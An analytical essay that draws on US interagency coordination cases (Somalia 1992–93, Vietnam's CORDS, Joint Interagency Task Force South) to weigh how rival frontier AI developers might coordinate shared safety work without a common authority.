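# Coordinating AI developers' safety work without a single commander: what US military and interagency practice suggests

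## Unity of command, unity of effort and the shared safety work of AI developers

Unity of effort is the US military's name for coordination towards common objectives among organisations that do not share a commander. Soldiers, diplomats, police and aid officials often work on the same problem while each group answers to its own superiors. US officials have developed methods for this, chiefly jointly written campaign plans and coordinating committees. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a related problem because some safety tasks need several of them to act together and none takes orders from another. Military planners did not have these companies in mind, so any lesson for them is an inference, which is weaker the more the government methods relied on state authority.

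### Command and coordination in US doctrine

Joint doctrine is the official guidance that US commanders follow unless they judge a situation exceptional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Interorganizational Cooperation* (2016), also numbered Joint Publication 3-08, covers work with civilian agencies, allies, charities and companies. It defines three terms:

- **Unity of command** means that a single commander has the authority to direct all assigned forces towards a common objective.
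- **Unity of effort** means coordination and cooperation towards common objectives, even where the participants belong to different commands or organisations.
- **Unified action** is the work that produces unity of effort: synchronising, coordinating or integrating the activities of other bodies with military operations.

US military manuals mostly support the view, common in popular accounts, that campaign plans and committees can replace a unified commander by creating unity of effort. Joint Publication 3-0, on joint operations, counts unity of command among its twelve principles but treats unity of effort as paramount where agencies or allies make a single command impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise tell commanders who do not control every element to seek cooperation and build consensus, but they add that on the military side unity of effort begins with unity of command. The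 federal method links organisations that each have someone in charge. Companies also meet that condition, since a chief executive can usually commit the firm.

A general cannot legally take charge of everyone. The president appoints an ambassador, with the Senate's consent, as a personal representative to the host country. The ambassador normally has authority over all US government staff there except those under a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for US forces in a region. US law also keeps military forces within the Defense Department's command structure when they support another agency, according to an extract from Joint Publication 3-0 in The Lightning Press' *Unified Action*. So neither the ambassador nor the combatant commander can give the other orders, and their chains of authority meet only at the president.

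A general cannot command other departments either. Congress establishes each one by statute and funds it for its core tasks, so a department may lack the legal power or the money to do what a general wants, even if its staff are willing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct planners to pass such conflicts up the military chain of command when they cannot resolve them. Disputes inside an embassy can likewise go up to Washington, where the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, brings the departments together. The council or the president can name a lead department when it is unclear which one should lead.

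### What a campaign plan contains and what a committee does

A campaign plan coordinates the work of several organisations across multiple operations over time. Its objectives describe the conditions the participants want to bring about. Lines of effort, a term from the planning manual Joint Publication 5-0, group tasks by purpose, such as security or governance. The division of labour sets out who leads each task, who supports it and with what resources. Phases put the work in sequence and mark when the lead passes from one organisation to another, for instance from the military to a civilian agency. Measures let the participants judge whether they are making progress or need to change the plan.

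A combatant command's plan puts much of its material on other departments in an annex on interagency coordination. The annex sets out the capabilities the military would like from them, a shared account of the situation and the common objectives. The secretary of defense approves the plan. Other departments usually give their views but do not co-sign it, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out. The annex therefore contains contributions that the planners assume or request but cannot order.

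Getting several departments to agree on a common plan is slow. The *Unity of Effort Framework Solution Guide* (2013), from J7, the Joint Staff directorate that develops the joint force, describes one procedure. A facilitating organisation identifies who has a stake in the mission. The participants agree on common objectives, a description of the operating environment and categories of work. Each then fills in a matrix showing where it is active and what its top priorities are, and the facilitator merges the results to find where several organisations' efforts meet. An optional last stage is detailed planning for those points.

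Joint Staff J7 estimates that the procedure takes six to eight months or more, with three or four meetings and up to 80 hours of work for each participant. It does not require anyone to change their internal planning, which would make it easier for a company to accept. The worked example, on organised crime in the Western Hemisphere, uses invented data, so it provides no evidence of the procedure's results.

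A coordinating committee is a standing body where organisations exchange information and agree on joint action, but it has no power to command its members. An embassy's country team partly fits this description. Each agency's senior representative presents their agency's position and reports the team's views back to it, but the ambassador, who chairs the team, has authority over most of its members. The civil-military operations centre is a closer fit. Soldiers, officials and relief workers meet there to coordinate, and the centre generally neither sets policy nor directs operations. The usual weakness of such bodies is that members in the field often cannot speak for their organisations, so decisions are delayed while they consult them. Agencies also exchange liaison officers, who work inside another organisation but still answer to their own.

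### Oakley's committee in Somalia

The US-led intervention in Somalia from December 1992 to May 1993 relied heavily on committees. Civil war and drought had caused famine, and armed gangs were looting relief supplies. Lieutenant General Robert Johnston commanded the coalition force sent to protect deliveries. Robert Oakley, a former ambassador serving as the president's special envoy, ran the political side.

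Oakley held regular meetings with military officers, diplomats, relief organisations and UN agencies, which Lieutenant Colonel Rob Lyman calls a coordination committee in *Taking the lead* (Armed Forces Journal, 2008). The envoy's staff and the general's staff met several times a week, and Oakley gathered key people from both every evening to review the day and suggest next steps. A civil-military operations centre also briefed close to 100 people each morning. Officers there shared security information, explained their plans and arranged escorts for food convoys. *Operations in Somalia*, an appendix to a US Army manual on urban operations, counts the centre among the innovations that made the intervention work.

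Despite long discussions, none of these meetings settled a dispute over the relief organisations' guards. Most of the organisations had hired heavily armed guards, many of them militia members, and the military did not want their weapons on the streets. Relief workers felt safer with the guards, or feared reprisals if they dismissed them. No official had authority over both the military and the relief organisations.

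Oakley and Johnston had to agree with each other, although both served a president who could have overruled either. Oakley was not ambassador to Somalia, and even an ambassador has no authority over troops under a combatant commander, as Johnston's were. Lyman therefore overstates the case in attributing the committee's early success to Oakley's power, as the president's representative, to assign tasks to all American agencies.

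The UN mission that took over in May 1993 had a more complicated command structure. The UN controlled the American logistics units, while the US regional command, whose commander was outside the country, kept control of the quick reaction force and a special operations task force. *Operations in Somalia* describes unity of effort under this arrangement as nearly impossible. The comparison with the earlier mission is imperfect because the UN mission also had a far wider mandate, which included disarming the clans and rebuilding political institutions. The structure became even more complicated after the October 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which 18 US soldiers died, yet the same appendix reports close cooperation among the semi-independent units during the withdrawal that followed. By then everyone shared the goal of protecting the force and getting it out.

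Lyman concluded that coordination requires authority. Armed Forces Journal noted that the interagency groups on military staffs could give advice but could not set policy, assign tasks to agencies or commit the agencies' resources. Lyman proposed giving each mission a director with power over all American resources in the region. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, by contrast, warn that a rigid focus on command can damage relations with civilian partners.

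Survey evidence partly supports both positions. Severance (2005), in *Characterizing the Construct of Organizational Unity of Effort*, drew on interviews, focus groups and surveys with 448 military and civilian respondents and found four underlying factors: organisational context combined with relations between people; leadership and decision-making structure; strategic orientation; and infrastructure and resources. However, these factors reflect what practitioners believe matters, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of successful and failed missions.

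### What AI developers could do together

At the end of 2026, the leading frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models in the United States, and DeepSeek is among the Chinese companies some months behind the leaders. Shared safety work means safety tasks that several such companies do together or under common rules. The list below ranks five kinds from lowest to highest commercial cost, inferred from what a company would have to give up for each.

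1. **Exchanging threat reports.** Companies tell one another about attacks on their models and attempts to misuse them, as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already do. Most of this information concerns outsiders, so sharing it costs little.
2. **Testing one another's models.** A developer lets a rival look for dangerous behaviour in its model. The rival may find an embarrassing flaw or learn something useful about a competing product.
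3. **Common incident rules.** Companies agree on what counts as a safety incident, whom to tell and how quickly. Each then has to disclose failures at a moment it did not choose, perhaps with lawsuits or regulators to follow.
4. **Common test and audit standards.** Developers measure their models against the same thresholds and let outsiders check the results. A model that fails may miss its release date.
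5. **Joint pacing.** Developers deliberately slow the rate at which their models become more capable, without stopping development, as a proposal of September 2026 asked them to do together. This reaches the main product, and a company that slows down while a rival does not may lose its customers and its lead.

The incentives also change along the list. A company that receives a useful threat report benefits at once, so it has a reason to keep the exchange going. Under joint pacing, each company benefits from the others' restraint but could gain by quietly abandoning its own. Cheating is also harder to spot, because a training run takes place inside the company's own systems.

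The US military's manual contains a precedent for the first item. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe information sharing and analysis centres, through which private companies in some industries exchange sensitive and sometimes proprietary information about threats. The manual contains no comparable precedent for the last item.

### What the agencies have and the companies lack

Federal agencies share a president who can settle their disputes, a budget process and a legal duty to carry out national policy. AI developers share none of these. They answer to their own boards and investors, raise their own money and compete for the same customers and researchers, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. A government can impose rules on the companies in its territory, but no government has authority over both American and Chinese developers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff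 also expect less of companies than of agencies, describing private firms as largely motivated by business or other institutional interests.

Agencies often disagree, though. They interpret the same policy in light of their own missions and set different priorities, and the money that Congress ties to particular programmes frequently hinders cooperation. A president cannot attend to every dispute, so much of the daily work relies on persuasion, compromise and personal acquaintance, which rival developers could in principle use too. It is hard to know how far persuasion succeeds because both sides are aware that someone above them could impose an answer. The government cases can only partly settle this, since a president had authority over the agencies in each of them.

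### Five questions for every case

Five questions help separate what the participants achieved by agreement from what they achieved because they had a common superior. The questions apply to both government and industry.

1. **Who can settle a dispute?** The president can decide between two departments. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but it cannot tell them how much caution to agree on in the first place.
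2. **Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind?** A plan may carry several organisations' names and still bind only the one whose superior approved it.
3. **Who controls the people and equipment?** A liaison officer still reports home, whereas an official on full assignment works for the host organisation as its own staff do. For AI developers the equivalent resources are researchers, models and computing power.
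4. **Who can see what the others are doing?** An ambassador has the right to read nearly all communications to and from the agencies in the embassy. Competing companies have no such right over one another and would have to grant it.
5. **What happens to a participant that leaves?** A federal department can drag its feet but cannot resign from the government. A company can walk out of a voluntary arrangement, and if the arrangement was costly, leaving may put it ahead of those that stay.

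## Vietnam, 1965–1967: coordinating committees replaced by a single manager

The American effort in the villages of South Vietnam provides the strongest evidence against relying on committees. In the mid-1960s several US agencies were trying to win the countryside back from the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, through work they called pacification. Soldiers and police would keep the guerrillas out of a village while officials and aid workers built up its services and government. The participants included the US military command in Saigon, the Agency for International Development (USAID), the CIA and the US Information Agency. They first coordinated through a committee, but in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson gave the whole task to a general with a civilian deputy.

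### The Mission Council

Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became ambassador in July 1964 and turned the embassy's country team into a more formal Mission Council. Its members were the ambassador and deputy ambassador, the heads of the main civilian agencies, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam. According to *Re-emphasis on Pacification*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the council met weekly with an agenda and minutes. An executive secretary followed up on its decisions, and smaller committees handled problems that involved several agencies. Members usually reached a consensus, and the ambassador decided when they could not.

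Alexis Johnson, Taylor's deputy, thought the meetings were useful mainly because they pressed staff to settle issues beforehand. That did not help much in the provinces. Each agency had its own staff and its own channel to Washington, and from 1964–65 each had its own people in the field, who reported to their own agency's chiefs. Americans in the same province received conflicting instructions. USAID's public safety advisers and the advisers to the police Special Branch worked with the same Vietnamese officials but shared a superior only near the top of the mission.

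Some of the largest decisions bypassed the council. During 1965 the US Marines around Da Nang shifted their effort from pursuing enemy units to securing villages, while other American forces kept to a different strategy. The Pentagon Papers strongly suggest that the Marines made this choice almost entirely within their own service, without Westmoreland or the civilian leaders.

Henry Cabot Lodge, who replaced Taylor as ambassador in August 1965, argued for pacification but did not want to manage the agencies. As the council's chairman, he had the authority to settle disputes but was reluctant to use it. He was partly responsible for the council's failure, and a more active ambassador might have got more out of it, but the system had been shaky even under Taylor.

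The agencies could not agree on a remedy either. At a conference in Warrenton, Virginia, in January 1966, they presented rival organisation charts. USAID opposed any change to the separate chains of command in the provinces. The mission's public affairs director wanted every council member to keep direct access to the ambassador. The State Department proposed a central organisation that would have been little more than another coordinating committee. The Pentagon Papers observed that "one does not reorganize voluntarily; the impetus comes from without."

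### The Office of Civil Operations

President Johnson first tried to give more authority to the people who coordinated the agencies. In early 1966 he put William Porter, the deputy ambassador, in charge of the civilian agencies in Saigon. His order in the *National Security Action Memoranda* also made Robert Komer, a White House aide, responsible for directing and supervising the non-military programmes from Washington. Komer pressed the mission so hard that Lodge nicknamed him "Blowtorch".

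Porter had responsibility but little control. In August 1966 an interagency study group made recommendations on pacification. The agencies said they accepted most of them, but each decided how quickly to act, and Porter had almost no staff to check whether they acted. Four decades later, *Herding Cats* (Carafano 2006), a lecture on US interagency operations, described a similar pattern in which several departments with a major stake in an operation usually agree to do what they are already doing.

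In September 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara drafted a proposal to put pacification under Westmoreland. Komer and the Joint Chiefs supported it, while the State Department, USAID, the CIA and the US Information Agency opposed it. Nicholas Katzenbach, the new under secretary of state, suggested merging the civilian staffs and leaving the military separate. The president accepted this compromise but gave the civilians only 90 to 120 days to make it work. After that he would reconsider giving the whole programme to the military.

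Lodge announced the Office of Civil Operations on 26 November 1966. It brought together field staff from USAID, the CIA and the mission's public affairs office, with one director in each region and one representative in each province. Within months it had achieved several things that the council had not:

- **Joint plans.** Staff from the three agencies wrote the first integrated American plans for pacification. They also asked the military for contributions, which startled Westmoreland's command into more intensive planning of its own.
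- **One civilian voice.** American civilians in each province dealt with the Vietnamese province chief as a single team, a change that most observers thought the chiefs welcomed.
- **Shared offices.** Advisers to different branches of the police began to work together after moving into the same building.

Officials remained loyal to their own agencies. Lodge went on leave for about a month soon after the office opened, so Porter had to run the embassy. That left Wade Lathram, a cautious administrator from USAID, to face agency heads who outranked him. CIA officers in the field often refused guidance from the new office's representatives, and their headquarters in Washington continued to deal with them directly. Westmoreland would not accept plans that limited his freedom to move troops.

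At a meeting on Guam on 20 or 21 March 1967, Johnson told senior officials that it was time to transfer pacification to the military. The merged civilian office was less than four months old and had not filled all its provincial posts until January. The Pentagon Papers leave open the possibility that Johnson had tentatively decided on the transfer the previous autumn and let the civilians reorganise first to ease it. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether a merged civilian organisation could have succeeded with more time.

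This episode is more informative about the effect of a superior's power. At Warrenton, the agencies had resisted giving up control of their field staff. Ten months later they accepted a merger because the president ordered it and threatened to put the military in charge if it failed.

### A civilian inside the military command

Johnson's memorandum of 9 May 1967 made Westmoreland responsible for the American role in pacification and appointed Komer as Westmoreland's deputy, with the personal rank of ambassador. Komer was to supervise both the military and civilian programmes, which were combined in an organisation called Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS).

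Ellsworth Bunker, Lodge's successor, announced the change two days later. He presented it as his own decision, although he had been in Saigon for less than two weeks and Komer had drafted the statement. The agencies had not negotiated the arrangement among themselves. The CIA memorandum *Proposed Reorganization of the U.S. Pacification Effort* (1967) records that the agency learned second-hand what the president had decided at Guam.

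The new chain of responsibility had four levels:

1. **Saigon.** Komer ran pacification under Westmoreland, who reported on it to Bunker.
2. **Regions.** The civilian regional directors became deputies to the American military commanders there.
3. **Provinces.** One senior adviser, either a soldier or a civilian depending on local conditions, led the American team.
4. **Districts.** Advisers worked under the province team, at the lowest level of the single chain.

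Civilians thus gave orders to soldiers in some places and took orders from them in others. Lathram stayed on as head of the central staff, with a general as deputy. By late 1969 CORDS had about 7,600 advisers in the provinces and districts, roughly 6,500 of them military. One reason Bunker had given for the choice of Westmoreland was that the military already had most of the advisers and supplies that pacification needed.

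The clearest example of what a manager could change was the reporting lines. American advisers in a province had answered to the senior adviser of the local South Vietnamese army division. The 1966 study group wanted to remove the divisions from the chain because it believed a purely military unit could not direct civilian work. Westmoreland called the idea illogical. In 1967 Komer revived it from inside the command, on the advice of John Paul Vann, a former army officer turned civilian official, and Westmoreland approved it. The regional deputy for CORDS would now write the senior province adviser's performance report, which gave the adviser a personal reason to treat pacification as the main job.

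CORDS did not give the Americans authority over the South Vietnamese government. Komer (1970), in *Organization and Management of the New Model Pacification Program*, described pacification as an essentially Vietnamese effort, even if the United States largely sponsored it. The Foreign Service Journal (2016) calls his campaign against South Vietnamese corruption the most vigorous and sustained American attempt of its kind. Without that authority, he still had to work largely through regular liaison and reviews of plans and budgets. The two governments still depended on unity of effort, even after the Americans had moved closer to unity of command on their own side.

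### Komer's case against committees

Komer left Vietnam in 1968. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), a report for the research organisation RAND, he argued that the United States failed there mainly because its agencies kept doing what they already knew how to do. The army prepared for conventional battles and fought them where it could. The State Department practised ordinary diplomacy with a government that was falling apart. Pacification became "everybody's business and nobody's" because no agency specialised in it.

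On this account, better meetings would not have solved the problem, because each agency could sincerely support pacification and still spend its money and best people on its usual work. Komer recommended special organisations for unusual tasks, a single manager at each level where civilian and military work had to fit together, and enough staff for that manager to check results.

Later writers have also argued for command. An essay from Stanford University's Hoover Institution proposed interagency task forces whose leaders would answer to the president and have no strong ties to any one agency. Carafano wanted the most urgent task to determine which organisation took charge, with the military leading while an area remained insecure, for example. US officials generally did not follow this advice. In Iraq and Afghanistan, embassies and military commands wrote joint plans but kept separate chains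 of authority.

Komer had an obvious interest in the success of the organisation he had run, and he acknowledged that his view was "somewhat parochial". In his report, he names the weakness of the South Vietnamese leadership, administration and armed forces as perhaps the most important reason for the poor results, which limits how much the management structure can explain. He also writes that pacification remained small compared with the conventional war even after 1967. A single manager could direct the resources assigned to pacification more coherently, but had no power to make it the main American effort.

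### Disputed gains and the Phoenix programme

The mission's own assessment for the first quarter of 1967, shortly before CORDS began, found little overall progress. Security in the countryside improved markedly after 1968. The American Interest (2006) argues that the United States and its ally "more or less won" the war against the guerrillas before North Vietnam's conventional army decided the outcome.

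Historians disagree about how much credit CORDS deserves for the improvement of 1969–71. Its defenders point to the larger advisory effort and the attention that local security finally received. Sceptics give more weight to the Viet Cong's heavy losses in the Tet offensive of early 1968, the presence of more than 500,000 American troops, and the flight of villagers from contested areas. Komer accepts that many other factors contributed, and calls whether an earlier pacification effort would have changed the result a historical "if". The effects of CORDS are hard to separate from those of the other changes because they overlapped in time and no province kept the old arrangement as a comparison. The case that CORDS was a better way to run an organisation is therefore much stronger than the case that it changed the course of the war.

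CORDS also oversaw American support for the Phoenix programme, which aimed to dismantle the Viet Cong's political organisation. American advisers helped South Vietnamese police, soldiers and intelligence officers pool information about suspected members, whom they tried to capture, persuade to defect or kill. Critics called Phoenix an assassination programme, accused its officers of torture and of detaining people without a fair trial, and argued that quotas encouraged false accusations. William Colby, who succeeded Komer at CORDS, told Congress in 1971 that the programme had killed more than 20,000 people since 1968. He said most of them had died in combat and denied that assassination was the programme's purpose, but acknowledged abuses.

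Phoenix is a difficult case for defenders of unified management. A common chain of command makes it easier to combine several agencies' information and staff, whatever the purpose. It can also remove a safeguard, since an agency that controls its own people can refuse to lend them to an operation it considers wrong. The same reasoning applies to safety bodies, where a manager with the power to override reluctant participants can do so even when their objections are right.

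### The five questions before and after May 1967

The table compares the Mission Council period, including the short life of the Office of Civil Operations, with CORDS.

| Question | Before May 1967 | After May 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | The ambassador could, but disputes in the field often had to reach agency chiefs or Washington first. | Komer and Westmoreland could settle most disputes about pacification, with Bunker above them. |
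| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | Agencies wrote their own plans. The merged civilian office wrote joint ones, which Westmoreland did not accept as binding. | Komer's staff planned for American advisers, both civilian and military. The South Vietnamese government remained free to disagree. |
| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each agency controlled its own until the civilian merger, which several continued to resist. | CORDS directed the advisers. Westmoreland kept control of combat troops. |
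| Who can see what the others are doing? | Council members exchanged papers, but Porter had few staff to check what happened in the provinces. | Mixed teams reported through one chain from district to Saigon. |
| What happens to a participant that leaves? | An agency could ignore guidance at little cost. | An agency that withdrew its staff would have defied a presidential decision. |

The first and last rows show the most important difference from the AI industry. The US agencies in Saigon knew throughout the trial that Johnson could end their independence. In December 1966 the Washington Post reported signs that the military would take over if the civilian office failed. If AI developers cannot agree on a safety plan, nobody has the authority to put someone like Komer in charge of them.

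## Joint Interagency Task Force South: agencies that lend ships and staff but keep control of them

Joint Interagency Task Force South tracks boats and aircraft that may be carrying cocaine from South America, and guides ships and police to them. It is based at a naval air station in Key West, Florida. Military, police and intelligence agencies lend it most of its ships, aircraft and staff. It directs the ships and aircraft during operations, but the agencies decide how many to lend and can take them back. It therefore has more authority than the Mission Council had in Saigon, but much less than CORDS had.

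Officials often cite the task force as the most successful standing example of interagency cooperation. In *Joint Interagency Task Force–South*, a study for the US military's National Defense University, Munsing and Lamb (2011) conclude that the task force achieves unity of effort without unified command. They counted four branches of the military, nine other agencies and eleven partner nations in it. In Diálogo Américas' *JIATF South*, a later director put the numbers at 16 US agencies and 20 countries. The foreign members matter most for a comparison with AI developers because they share no superior with the Americans or with one another.

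### From a military task force to an interagency one

In the 1980s, neither the US military nor the police could stop cocaine shipments at sea on its own. The military had ships and radar, but the law barred it from searching and arresting civilians. The police could make arrests and had informants, but they had no navy. In its defence legislation for 1989, Congress made the Defense Department responsible for detecting and monitoring drug traffic heading for the United States, and the Coast Guard responsible for stopping and arresting the traffickers.

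The Defense Department set up Joint Task Force 4 in Key West that year, with no ships or aircraft of its own. Each day the task force told the armed services what it needed for the next 24 hours, and they decided what they could spare. The Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lent it equipment but could change or abandon a mission at will. Aircraft and ships routinely took orders from different command centres and pursued different targets. The DEA feared that leaks would endanger its informants, and military staff tended to classify information that the police wanted to use. Even so, the task force helped seize more than half of the cocaine that law enforcement agencies captured in 1991–93.

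President Bill Clinton ordered a review in 1993 that led to the National Interdiction Command and Control Plan of April 1994, which turned the Key West headquarters into Joint Interagency Task Force East. Civilian agencies were now supposed to fill some of its posts and put their ships and aircraft under its direction. But the Defense Department halved its contribution, partly because it no longer felt that it owned the task force, and Customs filled only eight of its 22 posts. For several years the new organisation stopped less cocaine than its predecessor had in 1992.

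Three changes around the end of the decade helped it recover:

- **A merger.** The United States had to leave its bases in Panama by the end of 1999. A sister task force there, which already had the name Joint Interagency Task Force South, merged with the one in Key West. Staff could now follow a shipment from the producing country to the sea without passing it between two headquarters.
- **A shortage of ships.** The task force could no longer afford to patrol and hope to find smugglers, so it invested in intelligence that showed where to look.
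- **An informant.** José Castrillón Henao, who had organised shipments for the trafficker Pablo Escobar, began to cooperate with US investigators. The FBI agent who ran the resulting investigation, Panama Express, had once lived next door to the task force's director and trusted him to protect the source.

In 2003 Southern Command, the US military headquarters for the region, gave the merged organisation its present name. The task force's area also grew to 42 million square miles after traffickers learned to zigzag across the boundary with a neighbouring task force.

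### One interdiction, step by step

A typical case passes through several agencies:

1. **The tip.** The DEA or another law enforcement agency learns from an informant that a boat will leave with cocaine.
2. **Fusion.** Analysts in Key West compare the tip with radar, images and intercepted communications to check it and predict the route.
3. **The search.** A patrol aircraft from the Coast Guard or Customs and Border Protection, the successor to the Customs Service, finds the boat and follows it.
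4. **The approach.** The task force sends a Coast Guard cutter, or a US Navy or allied warship with Coast Guard officers on board.
5. **The handover.** Once there is reasonable suspicion of smuggling, the task force passes tactical control of the ship to a Coast Guard district. A warship then takes down its own flag and flies the Coast Guard's. The captain keeps command of the ship, but the Coast Guard officer on board directs the law enforcement operation.
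6. **The boarding.** If the boat is foreign, the Coast Guard uses an agreement with the country of registration to confirm its status and search it.
7. **The prosecution.** The Justice Department, the State Department and the other country settle what happens to the crew and the drugs. Some smugglers become informants in return for a lighter sentence, which can produce the next tip.

No agency could do all of this alone. The fifth step also lets the military take part without exercising police powers it does not have.

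### Why agencies accept tactical control

Tactical control is the authority to direct where a ship or aircraft goes and what it does during a particular operation. The agency that owns the ship or aircraft pays for it, provides the crew and keeps the wider authority, called operational control. The task force can therefore move a borrowed aircraft within its area but cannot keep it if the owner needs it elsewhere. For example, the Coast Guard withdrew forces after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

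Customs took years to accept even this limited authority. It first sent liaison officers to sit in the operations room and help choose targets. Long negotiations over procedures followed, and one Customs representative admitted that his agency at first ignored the ones it did not like. By 2011 its successor was giving the task force as much as 80% of its planes.

The rules made lending less risky for the agencies. The task force has a manual of about 600 pages, which sets a single definition of tactical control for everyone. An organisation that cannot accept the common definitions does not take part. The task force's staff negotiated the procedures with the participating agencies and still work around each agency's limits. For instance, the US Air Force generally refuses to fly below 10,000 feet, so planners use Navy aircraft for lower flights.

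The agencies also have a say before an operation begins. The command team tries to reach consensus on each plan, and an agency can veto an operation that might expose its informant. The director can overrule most other objections but rarely does. Once the team has approved a plan, the agencies accept direct orders from the senior person in the operations room, who doesn't seek further consent.

Twice a year the partners meet to decide how many ship days and flight hours to offer for the following six to nine months. The leaders prefer not to put these promises in writing because they believe formal commitments would make agencies offer less. Civilian agencies usually provide what they promised or more, but the Defense Department and the Coast Guard are more likely to withdraw equipment for an emergency.

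### What Munsing and Lamb think made it work

Munsing and Lamb traced the task force's history and then examined its performance using ten factors that research on teams links to good performance, including purpose, authority, culture and leadership. They drew heavily on interviews with people who had worked there. They found that all ten factors contributed and reinforced one another, so their study does not isolate the effect of any one.

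Liaison officers are considered very important to the task force. Those in Key West are senior officials who can commit their agencies to action on the spot, unlike the members of many coordinating committees. The evaluators placed inside AI developers cannot do this for their own organisations. The liaison officers also hold leadership posts in the task force, so they help make its plans. The task force also sends out about a tenth of its own staff in 20 small teams, mostly in embassies, to support local law enforcement agents and pass information back.

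Partners also receive the credit. Agencies use drug seizures and prosecutions to justify their budgets, and their officials use them to win promotion. The task force avoids publicity, and for most of its history it had no public affairs officer. A separate committee decides who may prosecute, so the task force does not have to choose between its partners.

The task force's goal, stopping cocaine shipments, is narrow and easy to measure. At first it was too narrow, because the military considered its job done once it had detected a boat. Police wanted arrests and saw little reason to help. The leaders widened the goal to include prosecutions and the intelligence they produced, while still concentrating on cocaine. This gave each agency something it wanted from the same operation.

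Long service matters too, although the task force has less of it than its reputation suggests. More than half the staff change every two or three years, and learning the work can take a year or more. A core of permanent civilians compensates for this. Around 2011, one in four employees had worked on smuggling there for over a decade. One former intelligence director thought such people could also become resistant to change.

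Finally, everyone works from a common intelligence picture, a live map of suspected smugglers and friendly forces, though the partners do not all see the same material. The task force holds separate briefings for Americans, Europeans and Latin Americans, and removes details that would identify a source. It can therefore tell a foreign navy where to find a boat without revealing where the information came from.

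Munsing and Lamb disagree with some officials in Washington who told them that the task force was a special case, where cooperation was easy because nobody cared much about drugs. They say the agencies quarrelled over drugs for years, both before and after the government declared trafficking a threat to national security. They also compare the task force with Joint Interagency Task Force West, which began at the same time with a similar mission. The western task force never gained tactical control of other agencies' ships, had four directors in one year and developed little sense of common purpose.

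The comparison supports the study's argument but does not prove it, because the western task force dealt with different drugs and later moved to training foreign police. The study also examines an organisation that had already succeeded and relies on people who were proud of it. It is good evidence of how Joint Interagency Task Force South works, but weaker evidence that another group could copy it.

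### More seizures from fewer ships

According to Munsing and Lamb, the task force coordinated the seizure or loss of about 220 tonnes of cocaine in 2009, compared with 40 tonnes for the rest of the US government. They put its share of worldwide interdiction at more than 40%. Over two decades it had helped capture nearly 1,100 vessels and arrest about 4,600 people.

It achieved this with declining resources. Federal spending on interdiction between South America and the United States fell from $1 billion in 1992 to $569 million in 1995. Between 1992 and 1999 the Defense Department cut the flight hours it gave the task force by 68% and the ship days by 62%. In 2003 the task force could rely on 20 aircraft and 12 ships a day. By 2009 it could expect eight ships, four long-range patrol aircraft and four armed airborne units, yet seizures were more than 30% higher.

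The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly examined how officials measure such results. Its main criticisms concern the Defense Department. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the Department of Defense's Counternarcotics Performance Measurement System*, from 2010, found that staff at the task force and two regional commands rarely used the department's performance database to manage their work, preferring other data. In 2024 GAO still wanted the department to set measurable outcomes for its counter-drug objectives, because without them the department could not reasonably judge whether its activities were effective.

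The task force compared favorably with four other counter-drug task forces in GAO's *Drug Control* (2019), which reported that it was the only one of the five that measured outcomes as well as activity.

Seizures are nevertheless a poor guide to whether the wider policy is working. Munsing and Lamb set that question aside, but they acknowledge that most shipments get through and that traffickers can produce more or change their routes. Some began sending cocaine to Europe through West Africa. Joint Interagency Task Force South (2026) reported record seizures of 455.8 tonnes for fiscal year 2025, roughly double the 2009 figure. Better cooperation could explain the rise, but so could a larger flow of cocaine. AI developers would face a similar problem if they judged a safety partnership by how many threat reports its members exchanged.

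### Partners withhold information after the strikes begin

The cooperation depended on an understanding that information about a boat would lead to a boarding and an arrest. In September 2025 the US military began attacking suspected drug boats and killing the people on board. Southern Command, which directs such strikes, is also the task force's parent headquarters. A government that reported a boat's position to the task force now had to consider whether it was helping to select a target.

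In November 2025, Bertrand reported for CNN that Britain had stopped giving the US information about suspected boats in the Caribbean (*UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, 2025). Her sources said the British government considered the US boat strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Britain had typically sent this intelligence to the Key West task force, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's version of the report.

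Canada planned to keep working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used for strikes, according to CNN's sources, cited in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Gustavo Petro, then president of Colombia, ordered law enforcement intelligence units to suspend dealings with US security agencies while the strikes continued. Two Democratic members of Congress, Himes and Castro, quoted his order in *Letter to Director Gabbard Regarding Intelligence Sharing* (2025). They also noted that the heads of the Dutch intelligence services had publicly described sharing less with the United States.

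The British and American governments disputed the CNN report. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* notes that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called it false, but the article treats the British suspension as fact. In December 2025 a British minister told the House of Lords that Rubio and the British foreign secretary had dismissed the reports, but declined to discuss details. The chair of Parliament's intelligence committee added that cooperation was as strong as ever, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *United States Intelligence Sharing*. The minister also said that the general frameworks for sharing continued, which would be true even if Britain had held back one kind of information.

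It is unclear whether any British restriction is still in force, but the wider partnership survived. In April 2026 French, Dutch and American commanders met in Key West and signed charters on operations and intelligence, as Diálogo Américas' *US, French and Dutch Forces Sign Charter to Dismantle Cartel Operations* reported. The Royal Navy took part in the meeting, and the task force's director mentioned support from British and Canadian forces. The record seizures show little about how much harm the dispute did, because the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, only weeks after the strikes began.

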